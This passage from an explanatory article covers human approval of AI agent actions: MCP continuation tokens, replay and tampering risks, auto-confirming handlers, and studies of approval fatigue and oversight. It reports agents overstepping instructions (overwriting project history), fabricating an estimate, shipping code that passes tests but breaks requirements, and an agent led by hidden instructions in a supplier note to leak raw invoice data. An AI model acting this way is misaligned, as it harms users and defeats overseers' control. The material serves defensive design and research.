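  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_payment": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Pay $2,400 to Northfield Paper for INV-1182?",
          "requestedSchema": {
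            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "confirmed": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["confirmed"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "v1.kX93...f0Qa"
  }
}
```

The first request is now over, and no connection has to stay open. When the clerk confirms, the client sends the call again under a new `id`, with the answer and an exact copy of `requestState`:

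```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_supplier",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier": "Northfield Paper",
      "invoice": "INV-1182",
      "amount_usd": 2400
    },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_payment": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "confirmed": true }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "v1.kX93...f0Qa"
  }
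}
```

The payment service makes the payment and returns an ordinary result with `"resultType": "complete"`. It should check `confirmed` as well as `action`, because a client can return a form with `"action": "accept"` and the box unticked.

`requestState` is a continuation token. It can hold whatever the server needs to resume the work, so any copy of the server can handle the second request without having seen the first. The client must not read or change the token. The server's code starts again from the top on the second request, much as a LangGraph node does, so anything it did before asking needs the same precautions against being repeated.

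Because the client repeats the original call, the clerk can't edit the payment at this point. If the question showed $4,200, the clerk would have to refuse, and the agent would have to make a new call for $2,400. The payment service could add an amount field to its form, but the second request would then contain both amounts, and the developer would have to make sure the service paid the right one.

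A server may request a missing answer again, but it can't rely on the client returning. It may also send a token without a question, which means "try again later". Körbächer (2026) points out in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* that an overloaded server can use this to postpone work.

A server may ask a question only if the client has declared support for that kind of question. If the accounts agent's client can't show forms, the payment service must either refuse the payment or make it without confirmation. Körbächer recommends a clean refusal.

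### Protecting the token

The client stores the payment service's token on its own computer during the pause. Körbächer gives the example of a server that is about to delete three files and stores its progress in the token as readable text. A dishonest client changes "step 1" to "step 2" and swaps in a different file. The server then deletes that file, as if the user had already consented. Encoding the text in base64, a common way of packing data into letters and digits, wouldn't help because anyone can decode it.

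The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires servers to treat the token as if an attacker had written it, and adds these safeguards:

| Safeguard | Status | What it prevents in the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity protection | Required if the token affects permissions, access or business logic | The client changes "not confirmed" to "confirmed" |
| Binding to the user | Recommended | Another employee uses the clerk's token |
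| Binding to the request | Recommended | The client attaches the token to a call for $42,000 |
| Short expiry | Recommended | Somebody finds Friday's token in a log and uses it in March |

To detect tampering, the server can add a code calculated from the token's contents and a secret key. If the client changes the contents, the code no longer matches, and the client can't calculate a new one without the key. The contents stay readable unless the server also encrypts them.

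MCP's official Python library does most of this by default, according to the Model Context Protocol guide *Multi-round-trip requests*. It encrypts the token and ties it to the tool, the arguments and, where possible, the user. For questions the library manages itself, it also ties each answer to the question's exact wording. If a developer rewords the question during the pause, the server sends the question again.

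That last check can keep a run from resuming. If the payment service's question included a live exchange rate, the wording would change on every round. The server would treat each answer as out of date and send the question again until the client gave up.

The library's default key exists only in one running process, so a restart invalidates every open token. A company running several copies of the server has to give them all the same key. Developers who use the library's low-level server get no protection until they switch it on.

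### A ten-minute token and a 63-hour weekend

The Python library's tokens expire after 10 minutes by default, and the limit restarts with each round of questions. The clerk's weekend lasts 63 hours, so on Monday the payment service would reject the confirmation with the message "Invalid or expired requestState". It gives the same message for forged tokens and tokens from another user.

The company could ask the payment service to accept tokens for several days, but a stolen token would then also work for longer. For a payment, it is probably better to let the token expire and ask again.

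The accounts agent still needs its own saved copy of the work. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) demonstrates the combination with a LangGraph agent that calls a tool to make a destructive database change. The tool's server returns a question and a signed token that lasts five minutes. The agent then calls `interrupt()` and saves a checkpoint, and it repeats the tool call when the operator answers. The database change is simulated, and the demonstration uses only one copy of the server, so it doesn't test whether a second copy can take over.

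The agent uses the checkpoint to resume where it stopped, and the payment service uses the token to check that the second call belongs to the first. In Northfield's case the checkpoint would survive until Monday but the token wouldn't, so the agent would have to call `pay_supplier` again and receive a new question. Answering it automatically with the "yes" that the clerk has just given would defeat the purpose of the expiry, because the new question may show a different amount or account.

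### Why a valid token can work twice

None of these safeguards stops the same answer from working twice. Suppose the clerk confirms within ten minutes and the payment service pays $2,400, but the network fails before the result arrives, so the client resends the second request. The token is intact, the user and the arguments match, and the ten minutes aren't up. If the server kept no record of the first attempt, it accepts the request and pays again.

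The specification warns that the safeguards limit how long and where someone can reuse a token but don't guarantee single use. It requires servers that need single use to enforce it themselves. Körbächer suggests putting a random number in the token and recording it on the server when somebody redeems the token. The payment service then needs a database after all, but only for actions that must not happen twice.

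If all copies of the server share that database and it accepts each number only once, two copies can't both redeem the token. But the number protects only that token. If the token expires and the agent starts a new call for INV-1182, the new token has a new number. An idempotency key based on the invoice covers both calls.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published in May, covers the previous version of MCP. It states that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP" and that the responsibility falls to the client side, where developers may overlook it. It also recommends that messages carry expiry times and protection against replay. The July version of MCP recommends an expiry for `requestState` and makes servers responsible for single use where they need it, but the safety of repeating a payment call still depends on the payment service.

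### A handler can answer for the clerk

MCP's client libraries can run the whole exchange automatically. The developer registers a handler, a function much like AG2's `hitl_hook`, which the library calls whenever a server asks a question. In the Python guide's example, the server asks which region a new database should go in, and the handler answers "eu-west-1" without asking anybody. The Ruby example in Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* accepts a form and fills in the name "Alice". A host application for the accounts department could do the same:

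```python
async def handle_elicitation(context, params):
    return ElicitResult(action="accept", content={"confirmed": True})
```

This handler would confirm the Northfield payment and any other payment that required the same field. The payment service would receive the same message as when the clerk clicks "Confirm". Binding the token to the clerk's account wouldn't distinguish the handler from the clerk, because the handler runs under that account.

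In the Python library, `call_tool` returns only the final result, so a developer reading the agent's main code might see a tool call and a payment, with no sign of a question in between. Both libraries stop after ten rounds by default, which prevents an endless exchange but doesn't prevent the program from automatically answering "yes" to a question.

If the developer registers no handler, the Python library reports that the client doesn't support elicitation, and the call fails. The Ruby library raises an error that contains the questions and the token, so the application can show the questions and repeat the call later. In Python, a developer can also turn off the automatic exchange. The application can then store the token, show the question in another process and log every answer. An approval that may take more than a few seconds usually needs this, because otherwise the client's program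 has to keep running until the clerk answers.

For stronger evidence, a server can send a web address instead of a form. The clerk confirms on the payment service's own page, which can require a login, and the client then repeats the call.

### Checking Monday's answer

Suppose the payment service accepts tokens for four days, so that the clerk's answer on Monday is still in time. Before it pays, its code might make these checks, where `require` stops the payment if a condition is false:

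```python
def pay_after_answer(token, user, args, answer):
    pending = unseal(token)             # fails if altered or expired

    require(answer["confirmed"] is True)
    require(user.id == pending.user_id)
    require(user.may_pay(args["amount_usd"]))
    require(args == pending.args)

    invoice = ledger.fetch(args["invoice"])
    require(invoice.unpaid)
    require(invoice.amount_due_usd == args["amount_usd"])

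    bank.pay(args, idempotency_key=args["invoice"])
```

Systems that keep the paused run elsewhere need equivalent checks, even if they have no token.

#### The right approver

`may_pay` looks up the clerk's permissions on Monday. If the clerk moved to another department over the weekend, Friday's permissions shouldn't count.

Identifying the clerk can be difficult. The Python library binds a token to an individual only if the login data includes that person's identity. If the accounts agent uses a single account for the whole department, the payment service cannot distinguish between clerks. If a separate gateway handles the login, the library has no user to check unless the developer passes the user's identity to it.

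Binding also works only if the person who answers is the person who started the call. When a manager has to approve the clerk's payment, a retry under the manager's account fails. The host application could show the question to the manager and send the answer under the clerk's account, but the payment service's records would list the clerk as the approver. It would be better for the manager to approve on the payment service's own page, so that the service can record both people.

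Some systems attach the approver's identity to the answer. Ably, which sells real-time messaging, includes the sender's client ID with every message, so an agent can identify who approved an action. The application still has to check that this person was allowed to approve it.

#### The action that the clerk saw

An approval should apply to one tool call. OpenAI ties ordinary approvals to the call's ID. The code above compares the arguments, so the payment fails if the clerk approved $2,400 and the second request contains $4,200.

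The same arguments can mean something different after a software update. If developers change `pay_supplier` on Saturday to read amounts in cents but forget to rename the field, the arguments still match on Monday, and Northfield receives $24. OpenAI advises storing a version marker with any run that may wait a while, so that the application can resume it with the matching code. If the tool belongs to another company, the accounts department may never hear about the update. The NSA warns that an MCP server that users already trust can often change what it does without anyone having to approve it.

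#### Facts that still hold

LangChain recommends checking the facts again after a long pause, and an expiry time is a crude substitute for that check. An invoice can change within five minutes, while the token is still valid, or stay the same for a month, so the code above compares the amount due. If the clerk's decision also depended on Northfield's bank account, the service should put the account number into the token on Friday and compare that too.

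What happens to an unanswered question varies widely:

| System | If nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Ably | The approval stays open forever unless the developer adds a time limit |
| Temporal's example | The workflow cancels the action at the time limit |
| MCP's Python library | The token expires, after ten minutes by default |
| TanStack with server storage | The question blocks other requests on the thread |
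| Convex | A new, unrelated request to the model denies the action |

The last entry comes from *Tool Approval*, a guide from Convex, a database platform that also runs agents. Convex denies the open action so that the conversation contains no unanswered tool call. If the clerk asks the agent about another supplier before deciding on Northfield, Convex denies the payment even though nothing about the invoice has changed, and the agent has to propose it again. This is inconvenient, but safer than leaving an old "Approve" button working.

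For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises applications to "fail closed" (block the action) if a review times out. The same rule suits payments.

#### One payment

Checking that the invoice is unpaid doesn't always prevent a double payment. If two copies of the server handle the same answer at the same moment, both may find the invoice unpaid and send a payment order. The idempotency key lets the bank reject the second order.

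A run on a workflow engine still needs a key. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a durable workflow service that by default reruns a step after any interruption. Developers can choose an "at most once" setting, which AWS recommends for charging a payment card. But the setting applies to each retry separately, so a failed step may still run again unless they also turn off retries. With retries off, a crash can leave the payment unmade or its outcome unknown, and someone has to check with the bank whether it went through.

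AWS warns against making up a new random key for each retry, because the bank then can't recognise the repeat. It recommends calculating the key from the workflow's ID, the type of task and the contents of the request. That works when software repeats an identical request, but it wouldn't catch the mistake that started this example. A payment of $4,200 and a corrected payment of $2,400 have different contents, so they get different keys and the bank would accept both.

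If the key were the invoice number, the bank could treat the second order as a repeat or a conflict, and the company would learn that the first had gone through. A company that pays some invoices in instalments would need to add the instalment number to the key.

When a run fails partway, the software should check what happened before it asks the clerk again. Pydantic's agent tools can keep a ledger that separates completed tool calls from those that may or may not have run. If `pay_supplier` is in the uncertain group on Monday morning, the agent should check with the bank whether INV-1182 was paid before it shows the clerk another "Confirm" button.

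## Do people catch mistakes at these pauses?

The clerk can press "Approve" on the Northfield payment without looking at the invoice, even if the software holds the payment over a weekend, shows the question on the right screen and matches the answer to the right call. Usage records from coding agents cover millions of real interactions, but researchers can rarely tell from them which approvals were mistakes. They can identify mistaken approvals in experiments because they plant the errors themselves, but the tasks are invented and the participants have little to lose.

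### What usage records reveal

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93%. Users also start a quarter of interactive sessions in the mode that skips the prompts.

A high approval rate can result from good proposals or careless review. Suppose the accounts agent proposes 100 payments and three are wrong. A clerk who checks every invoice and refuses those three approves 97%, but so does a clerk who refuses three at random and probably lets all three wrong payments through. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewing agent in OpenAI's Codex, which can't get bored, still approves around 99% of the requests it receives.

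Anthropic supports its suspicion that users click reflexively by comparing single commands with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they read plans more closely than commands. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one just to ask for a change.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A product that uses past approvals to decide what to allow automatically could therefore permanently allow actions that users approved only because they were tired.

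Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by the number of sessions they had behind them:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it runs, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and the default settings at the time pushed beginners towards approving each step. People who disliked the product may also have left long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have differed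 from other users from the start.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 user interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements. The figures don't show how many interruptions came in time to prevent damage, or how many mistakes users didn't interrupt.

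Claude also stops on its own. It requests approval in 11% of those stops and offers a choice between approaches in 35%. A user can't choose between approaches with an automatic "yes", so these questions may test attention better than permission prompts do.

Approving actions is only part of supervision. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. A developer who approves every command may still read all the code afterwards, but the clerk can't stop a payment once the bank has settled it.

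### The case against frequent prompts

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking users for approval more often can protect them less. It compares two hypothetical guards for the same coding agent, one that asks the user about five actions and another that asks about hundreds. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second guard's user is clicking automatically and approves the malicious request hidden among them.

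Anthropic tested something close to this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

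The decline fits the fatigue argument, though it might partly reflect which testers were still answering. Testers who click without reading get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among those who reached fifty prompts.

About five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on, when they had seen few prompts, which is harder to explain by fatigue. Some may have brought the habit of approving prompts from other software, and some may not have recognised the danger. Others may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment could hurt them. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. The code wasn't theirs, so they had less reason to read the prompts than an accountant who will have to explain a missing $1,800.

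In the same experiment, the testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that Claude Code's classifier let through. This gives a rough idea of what a person adds to automatic screening.

Prompts can also fail because users turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, the user had allowed all actions without prompting. In 31, the prompt showed a command, such as `python3 setup.py`, but not its effect on the user's files. Incident reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how many accidents the prompts prevented.

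According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), users of commercial agents who want fewer prompts often have only one alternative, a reviewing model over which they have little or no control.

### Prompts that show more

Some mistakes don't show in the approval prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a careful reader would have no reason to refuse.

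Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
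| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging it may have helped further, but the estimate is too uncertain to tell. After adjustment, the fourth prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the third, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with both the third and fourth prompts.

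More informative prompts take more time and effort to review. At the median speeds in the table, 100 short prompts would take 27 minutes and 100 of the most detailed ones would take 55. The volunteers' workload score rose from 27.3 to 43.0. The volunteers also saw far more bad requests than a real user would, which probably kept them alert. If only one request in a hundred were bad, a user might stop reading the extra details too.

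For Northfield, a better prompt would at least show the $4,200 next to the invoice total.

### Fewer prompts

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that reducing fatigue by showing people fewer prompts is enough to improve their decisions. In the study, 113 US participants who don't work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

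| How the system decided | Participants | Average prompts | Excess actions blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| The user wrote rules beforehand | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

The model in the second row referred all seven excess actions to the user, but participants still approved 46% of them. They saw little more than half as many prompts as the first group, yet blocked no more. Eighteen prompts in a session of about 11 minutes is far fewer than three hundred, though, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from reducing prompts over a working day.

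The group that wrote its own rules did worst. For each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, these participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the prompts came, they approved two-thirds of the excess actions. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test that.

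Some of those approvals may have reflected what people wanted. Yan counted $12 of travel insurance as an excess action because the task didn't include it, but a traveller might want it. Participants also spent no real money. Late in recruitment, Yan assigned new participants only to the rules group, so the comparison wasn't fully random. The rules group's difference from people who approved every action remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, but its difference from the model-screened group did not.

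Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, and their ratings did not differ reliably between groups. A company that asks its clerks whether they feel in control would learn little about whether they stop wrong payments.

Whether an agent should ask before acting depends partly on the stakes. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft Research prototype that works in a web browser alongside its user. It always requests approval for actions that its developers have marked as irreversible, and a model decides whether to request it in doubtful cases. Several of the 12 people who tried it saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but participants did want to approve payments and emails.

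Prompting users only before irreversible actions could remove most prompts, though Northfield's payment would still trigger one. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public interface for developers appeared irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude classified the calls from limited context.

### Reviewing the plan

A user can also review the plan once, before the agent starts, instead of approving each step. Magentic-UI lets people edit the plan directly, and its test users often did so to add their own preferences.

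Its developers also measured task success, but with a simulated user, a language model that had notes on how to solve each question. On 162 general research questions, the agent completed 30.3% alone and 51.9% with this help, though the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. When the helper was a stronger model without notes, the agent completed 42.6%. These results are good evidence that an agent benefits from help from someone who knows more than it does, but not that people find the errors in a plan.

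*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested real people on that. Its 248 participants used an assistant for six simulated tasks, including currency exchange and booking flights. Some could edit the plan, some could approve or change each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both and some could do neither:

| | Agent executed alone | User reviewed each step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent planned alone | 54% correct | 53% correct |
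| User could edit the plan | 47% correct | 56% correct |

These averages don't differ reliably, because involvement helped with some tasks and hurt with others. Three plans started with a perfect quality score of 5 out of 5, and their average scores fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 in the groups that could edit them. Editing helped in the currency task, where the original plan combined two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody succeeded with that plan unedited, while 10% to 13% succeeded when they could edit it.

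In the travel task, by contrast, the plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing each step raised success from 6% to 23%, while editing the plan alone didn't help. The Northfield mistake is similar. "Read the invoice, then pay it" is a good plan, and the wrong amount appears only when the agent carries it out.

Participation didn't make people better at judging whether to trust the assistant's plans. Every group was right only about half the time, and participation increased mental workload. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. Better plans would have fewer errors for users to fix and more correct steps they could break, so editing might now help less.

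### Watching the work and checking the result

People can also supervise by watching. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched agents use websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or preselected options. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation while supervising an agent than when they worked alone, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. Yet 66% said they had noticed no manipulative design while supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Stopping early protected them from tricks they hadn't seen, but it left tasks unfinished.

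Many users would rather return when the agent has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well that works in Magentic-UI. Its first study appears to draw on the same 12 sessions as the user study in *Magentic-UI*, where participants gave the system a favourable usability score of 74.58 out of 100. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had made up an estimate for a child's ticket because it couldn't find the price. Three of the six users noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

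Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve new participants used both displays to judge finished answers:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

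With so few participants, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying. The new display put green check marks next to requirements that the agent's record listed as complete, so a requirement wrongly listed as complete also got one. An accounting product could cause the same problem by showing "Amount verified" because the agent said it had done the check.

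*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that pass every visible check. The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six small programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but broke a less obvious requirement. Although the researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with recorded results.

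Participants' confidence was again a poor guide to whether the code was correct. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so this doesn't prove that slowing people down would help them find more defects.

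A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, though that group had only six people, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable. Participants also fixed 51% of the hidden defects in the second half of the session, after seeing the results of their first three tasks, up from 28% in the first half.

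Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents was not associated with success. This complicates Anthropic's picture of experienced users knowing when to step in, because practice with an agent may teach people to operate it without teaching them to recognise its mistakes. In the accounts department, someone who knows what Northfield usually charges may review payments better than someone who has approved a thousand of them.

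### Automatic screening and firm limits

Automatic screening looks much better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, but that comparison used commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic also tried an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. On 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. The 52 cases can't be used to tell whether people would have done better, because Anthropic selected some of them based on an employee's refusal of the action.

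In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic's data from real use is consistent with its experiment. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A model graded the harm, the flagged sessions don't represent ordinary ones, and Anthropic sells the product it was evaluating.

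The programmer Simon Willison accepts that screening is better than constant confirmation, but notes that the classifier still lets some dangerous commands through. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads than about accidental damage.

Firm limits on an agent reduce how much depends on any reviewer. OpenAI relies on Codex's sandbox for this in its own work, according to its *running codex safely*. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode. That figure measures the reduction in interruptions and doesn't show how much harm the arrangement prevents.

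Hossain and colleagues measured prevention more directly, in a test without human reviewers. Their monitor tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked actions that broke the user's instructions or that it couldn't assess. For one agent, the share of test cases in which an unsafe action took effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, while the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. The researchers wrote the test cases themselves, so the monitor might do worse with unfamiliar tools.

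The "never" rules that Yan's participants set blocked all 31 excess actions they covered, but participants chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules. The simulation sorted every action into the right category, but when Yan separately tested a model that sorted real tools by their descriptions, 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped got through.

The accounts department could make the comparison with the company's purchasing system a firm limit by having the payment service reject any amount that didn't match. That would stop the $4,200 payment whatever the clerk clicked. Someone would still have to phone the supplier to check new bank details.
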